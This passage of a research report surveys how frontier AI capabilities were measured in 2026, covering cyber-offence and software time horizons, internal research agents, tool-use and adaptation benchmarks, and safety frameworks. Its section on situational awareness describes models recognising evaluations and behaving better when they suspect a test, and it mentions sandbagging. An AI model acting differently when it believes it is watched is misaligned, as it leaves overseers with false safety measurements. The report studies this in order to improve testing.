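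Even a model's name was an unreliable guide to its capabilities. For the May post, AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. That difference could be chance, but the later version was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

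In May, AISI couldn't say whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. By December, according to the Jakarta Post, it was calling progress since April "striking" and said it had no evidence the acceleration would slow down. The main support for this is Zero Energy, which has no published human time and so can't be used to calculate a horizon or a doubling time.

Once every run on Zero Energy succeeds, a monitor can still track progress by recording time and cost as well as the success rate. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the range in 100% of runs. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about two and a half months later, took 15.4 hours and $168.

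Models can still improve on harder tests. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite uses real software and hardware and has four tiers of challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved an Elite challenge. Sol's nearly identical scores on the first three tiers suggest that the tiers don't rank the challenges by difficulty for a model, so a horizon fitted to them would mean little.

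Lyptus and AISI do agree on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Lyptus estimates about 5.7 months, and the National Cyber Security Centre, citing AISI, now gives 4 to 6 months. At Lyptus's growth rate, the horizon doubles roughly once in that time, so an attacker with an open-weight model would have about half the horizon of the best closed model.

### Reasoning without written-out steps

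The measurements so far concern agents that can write out their reasoning, use tools and try again after a mistake. A paper from June 2026 looked at reasoning without written-out steps, where growth was much slower. The doubling time was around a year (246 to 387 days, depending on the category).

The horizon in the fastest category doubled in 246 days, which is 2.8-fold growth a year. The slowest took 387 days, about 1.6 times as long, which is 1.9-fold growth a year. Lyptus's rate for cyber agents is 4.3-fold a year, and software's, which doubles every four months, is eightfold. A typical category took more than twice as long to double as agents did in either cyber offence or software.

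So how a model was allowed to work seems to have affected growth more than the subject did. This supports tracking enablers, since an evaluator who tested only unaided answers would have seen steady but undramatic progress in every category. But the two kinds of study used different tasks, which could explain part of the contrast. A better test would give one model the same problems with and without room to write, and repeat this for each new generation.

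### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Benchmark tasks have a fixed statement and a scorer, but researchers' requests often have neither. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an attempt to measure agents on such requests. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, dropped cases with an uncertain outcome, and grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

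The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate at completing two-to-four-hour tasks on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for inference and serving, which run finished models for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training and evaluation environments. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* uses broader categories for August to October and reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and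 43% for building research infrastructure.

OpenAI's headline figures give one rate for each type of work but no task lengths, so the differences between these percentages may partly reflect task length rather than domain. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, the difference between 79% and 25% corresponds to four doublings of task length. If both types of task take equally long, the horizon for monitoring is about 16 times the horizon for inference code. If monitoring tasks typically take 15 minutes and coding tasks four hours, the same percentages imply no gap. The actual gap is probably somewhere between these, because checking on a run sounds like shorter work than rewriting a serving system.

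A change in the mix of tasks could also have produced some of the rise over time. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. According to the September post, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code in January. By August, their output had grown notably for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two task types with the highest success rates.

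To illustrate how large this effect could be, suppose agents' success rates stay fixed at 25% on coding tasks and 79% on monitoring tasks. If researchers at first delegate only coding, then shift to 61% coding and 39% monitoring, the overall success rate rises from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The real shift was surely less extreme, and sorting tasks by length removes part of the effect. OpenAI also says that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would make the agents look worse than they are.

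### Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses these data and a similar Google DeepMind chart to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do at work. At 80% success, Naam puts the real horizon at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own data imply because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

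He compares these with 80% horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling. The inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about nine hours, and 41 times Google's, or about six hours. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, took the same approach with Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

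Part of Naam's gap was already known. METR thought an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than the newcomers it times. Naam acknowledges this, and also that *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had expected a gap between benchmark times and real ones. He replies that the gaps he finds are much more than tenfold. Dividing them by the full factor of ten still leaves gaps of about 3.3 and 4.1 times. METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks, which could plausibly explain gaps of that size, but nobody has shown that it does.

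Naam's other claim matters more for early warning. He argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predict. From the index, one would have expected rapid growth. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose 16.4 points a year from August 2025, and Epoch AI measured a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. At five points per doubling, those rates correspond to doubling every 3.7 and 4.3 months.

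OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group are about one doubling longer than those in the two-to-four-hour group, so each month's pair of rates gives a slope and a horizon. From March to October, the slope fell from about 0.69 to about 0.46, while the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes and the 80% horizon rose from 13 to 16 minutes.

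On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, much as it does on benchmarks, while the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. Agents improved more on the longest tasks than on somewhat shorter tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length, so the point where it reaches 80% hardly moved. AISI and METR found similar growth at both reliabilities on their benchmarks, so OpenAI's data may show something that benchmarks miss. Agents might keep failing some of people's real requests however short the task is, for example because the request is unclear.

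The calculation is fragile because it draws a line through two points at several hours, extends it down to 15 minutes, and ignores the changing mix of tasks. With a fixed slope of 0.6, both horizons would have doubled every three to four months. Naam's claim of slow growth at 80% is therefore plausible, but it doesn't show that agents in general are improving slowly.

Which horizon matters depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. A researcher who reviews the output can use an agent that fails half the time. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer helped by a 2024 model. By October, researchers were running 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per person per day. Someone worried about AI speeding up AI research should therefore follow the 50% horizon as well. The 80% horizon is more informative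 for an agent that has to work unattended, where one bad mistake ends the job, though it may still overstate what the agent can do.

The evidence comes from only two companies, and Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show growth. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. He also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, which METR attributes mostly to AI-assisted research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

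### Domains without a horizon series

For biology, the best evidence is still about uplift. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. This ratio can't be converted to hours. Human time is also an awkward measure of difficulty in a laboratory, because much of it is spent waiting for cells to grow, however skilled the person is.

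AISI also found that the average success rate on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Models still struggled to obtain new computing resources and keep access to them, so the average doesn't show how weak they were at the steps most likely to stop a real attempt.

For robotics, we have one comparison of speed but no trend. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes a set of robot tasks that people working with AI models finished in 181 minutes. Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, completed all but one in 9 minutes and 35 seconds. It couldn't return a ball to its starting position, which people had also found difficult. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the model. The 181 minutes can't be treated as a three-hour horizon, because they cover several separate tasks and the people had help from AI.

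Nobody appears to have published a comparable horizon series for law or finance. For written office work more generally, task length predicted success so weakly that a horizon would probably be misleading anyway.

The table shows the available figures. "Converted" marks the rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates, and a dash marks a figure not used in this comparison.

| Domain | Measure | Reliability | Level | Doubling time | Source |
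|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | METR's task suite | 50% | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6; interval 5 to 66) | About 4 months | METR |
| Software | METR's task suite | 80% | About 4 hours (Mythos Preview) | 4 to 4.2 months | METR; trend recalculated by AISI |
| Computer use | OSWorld and WebArena | 50% | About 1 to 2.5 minutes (early 2025) | Similar to software | METR |
| Cyber offence | Five benchmarks, mostly estimated human times | 50% | 6 minutes (mid-2025) | About 5 months | Peters |
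| Cyber offence | 291 tasks | 50% | 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens; 10.5 with 10 million (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 5.7 months since 2024 | Lyptus, in The Decoder |
| Cyber offence | Self-contained tasks, 2.5 million tokens | 80% | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5); newest models near the suite's limit | 8 months, revised to 4.7; later models faster | AISI |
| Reasoning without written-out steps | Several categories | – | – | 246 to 387 days | June 2026 paper |
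| AI research at OpenAI | Researchers' own tasks | 50% | About 2 hours 13 minutes (October 2026, converted) | About 5 months (converted) | OpenAI |
| AI research at OpenAI | Researchers' own tasks | 80% | About 16 minutes (October 2026, converted) | About 19 months (converted) | OpenAI |
| AI research at Google | Employees' own tasks | 80% | About 9 minutes | One period only | Naam |

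## Measuring tool use, learning from feedback and situational awareness

A time horizon combines many abilities in one figure. An agent that fails a two-hour task may have clicked the wrong button, ignored an error message or lost track of what the user wanted, and its horizon would be the same in each case. Separate tests of tool use, learning from feedback and situational awareness can help show which ability is missing. These tests are newer than METR's, though, and the harness can change their scores greatly.

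### Tool use belongs to the model and the harness

To use a tool, a model has to choose the right one, give it a correct instruction and interpret the output. The harness determines which tools are available, how many the model can call at once, and how much of the output it sees. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. It counts separating the model's contribution from the harness's among the field's most important open measurement problems.

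*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to the OSWorld computer-use test, introduces 108 workflows, such as submitting an expense claim. For that task, the agent must follow a written guide, fill in an old-fashioned web portal, gather receipts from email and a bank site, and find employee details in an earlier report. A new email may change the task halfway through. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask a simulated user before submitting anything.

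Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the workflows when it could make only one tool call per step and 18.2% when it could make several. The average share of each workflow it completed hardly changed (49.1% and 48.9%). The difference in completion rate amounts to only about five workflows, so some of it may be chance.

The best result in June 2026 was 20.6% of workflows completed in full, by Claude Opus 4.8 with several calls per step. The same model scored 54.8% on a partial-credit measure, which checks the final state of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints. Neither score can be calculated from the other, because checkpoint results are correlated. An agent that misreads the request tends to fail many checkpoints at once. If the results were independent, a model that passed each of 27 checkpoints 55% of the time would almost never complete a task, and it would have to pass each one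 about 94% of the time to complete a fifth of tasks.

Developers have since published higher scores, but for partial credit.

| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | Benchmark team, up to 500 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | Benchmark team, up to 500 steps, several calls per step |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark team, up to 500 steps, several calls per step |
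| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 65.7% | OpenAI's simulation, about 75 minutes per task |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 70.6% | Anthropic, average of five runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI's simulation, about 40 minutes per task |

The two simulation results come from OpenAI. Steel.dev, a company that collects benchmark results, notes that developers reported all three of the newer scores themselves and that Astra's covers only an offline subset of the tasks. Astra's 73% is a partial score, so it doesn't mean that Astra completes 73% of these workflows. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly equal partial scores, yet Opus completed 40% more tasks, so the newer partial scores don't reliably indicate how many tasks the newer models finish. The best full-completion rate may now be higher than 20.6%.

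Changing the available tools also changes what the test measures. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets an agent type commands as well as click, while most of the official baselines can use only the screen. A better score could therefore mean that the agent bypassed the interface, which may be very useful to a user but isn't evidence that the agent is better at clicking. The same project used one model, Qwen3.7-Plus, to do the tasks, play the simulated user and grade the answers that needed judgement. That grading accounts for only about 12% of the benchmark's points, so it can't explain a large gain.

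Agents' Last Exam covers a wider range of tools. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes it as more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional subfields. Agents can run shell commands, edit files, write code, search the web and call other programs' interfaces, and graders compare the resulting files with hidden references. In November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported a partial-credit score for GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 percentage points above that of Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison isn't quite even, because Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113. The leaderboard had dropped nine tasks from Fable's score because a fallback model was used on them.

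Skill with tools only partly carries over between domains. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks that need visual precision (51.2% against 43.9%), while Opus did better on tasks where the agent had to know when to consult the user (52.0% against 43.1%, on just six tasks). *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that a test across six platforms, from Windows to Android, found significant gaps in agents' robustness. A monitor that tests tool use on one platform shouldn't assume the result holds on others.

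Scoring only the final state can hide why an agent failed and what else it did. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) breaks more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses AI judges, checked against human annotations, to decide which ones an agent reached. This can distinguish an agent that clicks in the wrong place from one that types the wrong thing. Claude Opus 5 reached 75.7% of the subgoals, compared with a score of 83.4% on the original OSWorld. On OSWorld 2.0, one agent exposed a secret access key while uploading a code repository, and a test that checks only for the upload would count this as a success.

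### Responding to feedback within one attempt

People use "learning from feedback" for at least three abilities: correcting course during a task, working out how an unfamiliar environment behaves, and retaining lessons from one day to do better days later. A model can be good at one of these and very bad at another.

Evidence on the first comes from reading what agents do when something goes wrong. In the OSWorld 2.0 runs, every model devoted less than 7% of its activity to recovering from and repairing mistakes. That low share would be fine if the agents made no mistakes, but they failed most of their tasks.

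*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the agents' mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases (about 63% of all the failures) no agent acted on it. The mistakes typically came about a fifth of the way through the run, so there was usually time to correct them.

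The researchers studied only failures, which leaves out every run in which an agent noticed a problem and fixed it, so the 88% figure isn't the share of all feedback that agents ignore. Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, with a separate copy for each. The researchers compared its results with human labels where they could, but in 37 of 88 runs Claude placed the original error earlier than the step that people had marked as decisive. The two labels have different definitions, so Claude's earlier placements may be correct, but the comparison can't confirm that.

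One finding didn't depend on the annotator. In 26 of 58 runs with one hand-built system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Anyone using all 58 runs to measure how well agents respond to feedback would be measuring a software fault in nearly half of them.

### The expenditure horizon

A better test lets an agent run experiments and measures how much it gains from them. METR (2026) did this in July with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight specialised chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Further gains are hard to find, and a timer gives clear feedback on each attempt.

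METR's measure, the *expenditure horizon*, is the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to find easy gains quickly and then slow down, while people keep making progress. If *s*(*x*) is the agent's percentage speedup after spending *x* dollars, and people need $2,500 for each 1%, the horizon is the value of *x* at which:

*s*(*x*) = *x* / 2,500

Suppose an agent gains 1.2% from its first $1,000 and nothing after that. A person would gain 0.4% from $1,000 and would need $3,000 to match the agent's 1.2%. The expenditure horizon is therefore $3,000, even though the agent stopped making progress after $1,000.

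The $2,500 is an estimate based on about 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. Two leading contributors told METR how long six of their improvements had taken, which came to about 14 hours for each 1% of speedup. An AI judge read the code changes behind all the recent improvements and estimated 10 hours for the same gain. METR settled on 16 hours after correcting the judge's figure upwards, because the judge had underestimated the six known cases.

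METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including chips, and started them from a record set in March 2026. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR timed the results again. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached $3,300, with real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas from these two models were good enough to adopt, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Human contributors have put in roughly $250,000 worth of work, so the agents' contribution was small.

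The level of the horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people are two and a half times as productive as METR assumed, Opus 4.8's horizon falls by a factor of 27 and GPT-5.5 moves slightly ahead. The speedups don't depend on this assumption, so they are probably the better figures to track over time. Each model was run only once, which also makes the ranking of the top two uncertain.

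A model can also seem to be learning when it is using what it already knows. When METR started earlier runs from a 2024 record, the models reused improvements that people had published after that record, and one model said they were known. METR excluded those runs from its results and found no sign that any model knew of records later than the March one, but it couldn't rule out that developers had trained their models on the contest itself.

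The test left out GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers these models in a related contest, with 153 runs of 18 models. Fable 5 and Opus 5 took the first two places, and Opus 4.8 came fifth. Prime Intellect's scores don't convert into dollars, but they suggest that METR's figures are already too low for the best models. If a future agent is better value than a person at every budget, the agent and human curves will never cross, so there will be no expenditure horizon. METR would then report the cost of each 1% speedup for agents, as it does for people.

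### Adapting to an unfamiliar environment

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of a game it has never seen. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no explanation of the controls or the aim. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ten members of the public tried each game and that the designers kept only games that at least two of them could finish.

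The score measures how efficiently the player learns. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions to complete a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores about (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a limit on how far its score can exceed the human's. An AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels count for more. To save money, the testers stop an AI once it has used five times the human number of actions, by which point it could earn at most 4%.

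Claude Opus 4.6, the best model when the benchmark was released in March 2026, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The two harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning between actions and summarises long histories.

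| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings | Public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

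The public-set results for Sol come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but its explanation is convincing: Sol had to work out the game again after every action and could no longer see older moves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% still shows a large improvement in the model.

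The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. In the Standard harness, it did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). This may be because a model without private reasoning writes more of its reasoning in the notes, which the harness keeps.

The scoring formula makes progress look more sudden than it is. An AI that went from failing every level to completing them all with five times as many actions as people would gain only four points, although this would be a major advance. An early-warning monitor should therefore report the share of levels completed next to the score. Part of the jump is probably real, though. ARC Prize found that once the best models understood a game, they usually played it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI to solve games while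 still using far more actions than people.

Researchers disagree about why models scored low. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on these games depends on perception rather than planning. The designers had tried to rule this out. In one game, a specially built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% without changing how the game looked to the model, so the model could evidently see that game well enough. In another game, the score stayed at zero with the same harness, possibly because of poor perception.

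That second result also shows that a hand-built strategy can carry over very badly, even between games in one benchmark. For this reason, ARC Prize keeps most of its games private and makes them different from the public ones. It also warns that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations. A score of 99.9% is good evidence that a model can learn a small, consistent world from scratch, but much weaker evidence that it could adapt to a hospital's computer network, where the rules are inconsistent and other people keep changing things.

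### Keeping what was learned

Astra's notes and preserved reasoning helped it within a single game, but retaining a lesson for the next job is a different ability. Chen and colleagues point out that a system may be able to read an enormous amount of text at once and still start every session with no memory of earlier ones. Conversely, a system that remembers a user's preferences may never have completed a long task.

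UK AISI names two tests in this area, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. Both date from 2024 and contain questions about long conversation histories, such as what a user said several sessions ago or which of two statements is now out of date. They measure recall, so a model could answer every question correctly and still repeat a mistake it made in the first session.

The board-game benchmark that Epoch AI introduced in July 2026 is closer to what a monitor needs, because it concerns learning from experience and models did poorly on it. A direct test of retention would give a system a series of related jobs in separate sessions and compare it with an identical system whose memory testers wipe after each session. If the first system succeeds on the tenth job 60% of the time and the second 45%, memory has added 15 percentage points. Without the wiped copy, testers couldn't tell whether the system had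 learned or the later jobs were easier.

Such a test should also include a new domain, because retention is a general enabler only if what a system learns in one domain helps it in others. A system that has learned to check a form before submitting it should improve on many websites, whereas one that stores the layout of one company's website will improve only on that site.

### Situational awareness

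Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Me, Myself, and AI*, made the first broad attempt to measure situational awareness. Their Situational Awareness Dataset has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Models have to recognise text they wrote, predict their own behaviour, judge whether a message comes from a test or from real use, and follow instructions that depend on knowing what they are. All 16 models did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks.

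General knowledge only partly predicted situational awareness scores. Models trained as assistants scored higher than the raw versions they were built from, although the two did equally well on tests of general knowledge. Situational awareness therefore depends partly on how a developer trains a model, and a general capability index could miss changes in it. The dataset is now mainly of historical interest because all its models are several generations old.

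Later work concentrates on one part of situational awareness, *evaluation awareness*, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Both Gemini and people did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chat.

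A figure of this kind doesn't show how confident a model could be that it is being tested in everyday use, because that also depends on how common tests are. Suppose a model labels 80% of tests and 20% of real cases as tests. If half of the cases it sees are tests, 80% of those labels are correct, but if only one case in a thousand is a test, about 0.4% are. A question that mentions testing may also lead the model to consider the possibility when it otherwise wouldn't have.

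Another method is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports such remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated audits. This method avoids prompting the model, but counts only the suspicions the model writes down. If the rate falls in a later model, that model may be recognising fewer tests or writing down its suspicions less often. Anthropic therefore examined the model's internal activity, and found that suppressing signals associated with evaluation awareness sometimes led to worse behaviour. This is more direct evidence that awareness affects results, but outside testers often lack the access needed to gather it.

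Recognising a particular benchmark is a separate problem. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on an earlier set of puzzles, the prompt didn't name the benchmark and the grids contained only numbers, but the model's reasoning used the colours that the benchmark assigns to those numbers. The model had evidently seen similar puzzles in training, which could raise its score whether or not it realised it was taking a test.

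### Why this enabler affects the other scores

Human completion time isn't a natural measure of situational awareness. METR can pay an engineer to fix a bug and record how long it takes, but people have no equivalent to a model's task of working out which company trained it or whether it is in public use. People can judge whether a transcript looks like a test, as Needham's participants did, but a question that takes them twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard for a model. A monitor can report a model's accuracy against chance or against people, but it can't place the result on METR's chart or calculate a doubling time comparable with the one for software.

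Its more important difference is that a change in evaluation awareness can change the results of other tests. Let *r* be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, *t* the rate of some harmful behaviour in those runs, and *u* the rate in the runs it takes to be real. The measured rate is:

*m* = *r* × *t* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the runs it recognises as tests and 20% of the others. If it recognises 30% of the tests, the measured rate is 14.6%. If its successor recognises 90% but is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 3.8%. The developer would appear to have cut the problem by three-quarters, but the rate in real use would still be 20%.

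The same formula applies to capability scores if a model performs differently when it suspects a test. The risk is greatest in tests of harmful skills or behaviour, where a good score may have consequences for the model. It is smaller in ARC-AGI-3, where the instructions tell the model that it is playing a game and should try to win, so recognising the test gives it little reason to do worse.

Running the same task in a more and a less realistic version is more informative than discarding every run in which the model mentions a test. If the results agree, there is less reason to worry about the score. If they differ, the gap gives some idea of how much to distrust it, although the change in realism may also have altered the difficulty. Discarding runs doesn't fix the problem, because the remaining runs include those in which the model recognised the test without saying so. They also tend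 to be the more realistic or less alarming ones, where the model might have behaved differently anyway.

### Separate abilities or parts of long-task completion?

Tool use and correcting mistakes look largely like components of completing long tasks. A small extension of the earlier calculation for tasks with many steps shows how the second one works. If an agent makes a mistake with probability ε at each step and repairs a fraction ρ of its mistakes, the number of steps it can complete half the time is roughly:

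*n* ≈ 0.69 / (ε × (1 − ρ))

An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs half of its mistakes has a horizon of about 138 steps. If it learns to repair 90% at the same error rate, its horizon rises to about 690 steps. Making a fifth as many mistakes and still repairing half would have the same effect, so a monitor can't tell from the horizon alone whether the agent is making fewer mistakes or repairing more of them.

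On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the workflows that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than about 2 hours 45 minutes. The OSWorld 2.0 paper attributes most of the failures to lost constraints, missed messages and unchecked work, and few to basic problems in controlling the computer. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make each of these errors.

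Adapting to an unfamiliar environment looked much more like a separate ability in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a software time horizon of about 12 hours but scored 0.50% on games that most people finish within 20 minutes, so the first result would have been a poor predictor of the second. However, some of the apparent separation was probably due to the game harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. Astra's two scores show how much that can matter.

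The case for counting situational awareness as a component is the weakest. An agent should plan better if it knows which tools it has and how much it can remember, but knowing that it is in a test doesn't help it fix a bug.

Correlations between the scores won't show whether they measure distinct abilities, because newer models tend to do better on everything. The time horizon may not be a distinct measurement. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, argues that it might add little information beyond ordinary benchmark accuracy, and that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 had their time horizons.

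Experiments that change one thing at a time would be more useful. Researchers could take one model and a fixed set of long tasks, then switch its memory, tools or error messages on and off. If the time horizon falls sharply without error messages, it depends partly on the model's ability to use feedback. Researchers could also write tasks of equal length that differ in how much an agent has to discover for itself. ARC Prize ran an experiment of the first kind when it compared two harnesses, but it used games rather than long professional tasks.

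The other test is whether scores for adapting to new environments help predict which models do best in a domain that neither measure covers, such as running laboratory equipment. It would compare several models with about the same time horizon but different adaptation scores. If the adaptation score improves the forecast, it measures something that the horizon misses and deserves its own place in a monitor. If it doesn't, the money would be better spent on timing more people on long tasks.

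## How safety frameworks and official indicators use both levels

People who write safety rules for AI also have to choose between enablers and domains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a framework that ties levels of capability to safeguards. The European Union has a code of practice for developers of the most capable models, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has scales for describing what AI can do. All five cover some general enablers, but they differ in whether an improvement in an enabler triggers any action.

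### How OpenAI stopped tracking autonomy

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, tracked four risk categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI scored each model in every category, and a high enough autonomy score could block a release even if the other scores were low. The autonomy category combined general unsupervised work, AI research, and a model's ability to survive and copy itself outside the company.

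Version 2 split that category up. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts long-range autonomy and self-replication among its research categories, along with sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI studies these but doesn't set levels that require safeguards. It removed persuasion from the framework.

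OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists as plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. The table applies these criteria to long-range autonomy and, in the second column, to AI self-improvement, which OpenAI kept as a tracked category. The judgements in the table are not OpenAI's. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy roughly as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, without a person directing it.

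| Criterion | Long-range autonomy | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| There is a plausible route to severe harm | Yes, through a domain such as cyber | Yes, through faster progress in other domains |
| Tests can track the potential for that harm | Partly in April 2025, better since | Partly |
| The harm would be severe | Yes, if the attack is | Yes, if other dangers arrive before defences |
| The harm is new, not possible with older tools | Yes, for attacks that nobody directs | Yes |
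| The harm is immediate or can't be undone | Depends on the attack | Doubtful, since it would build up over months |

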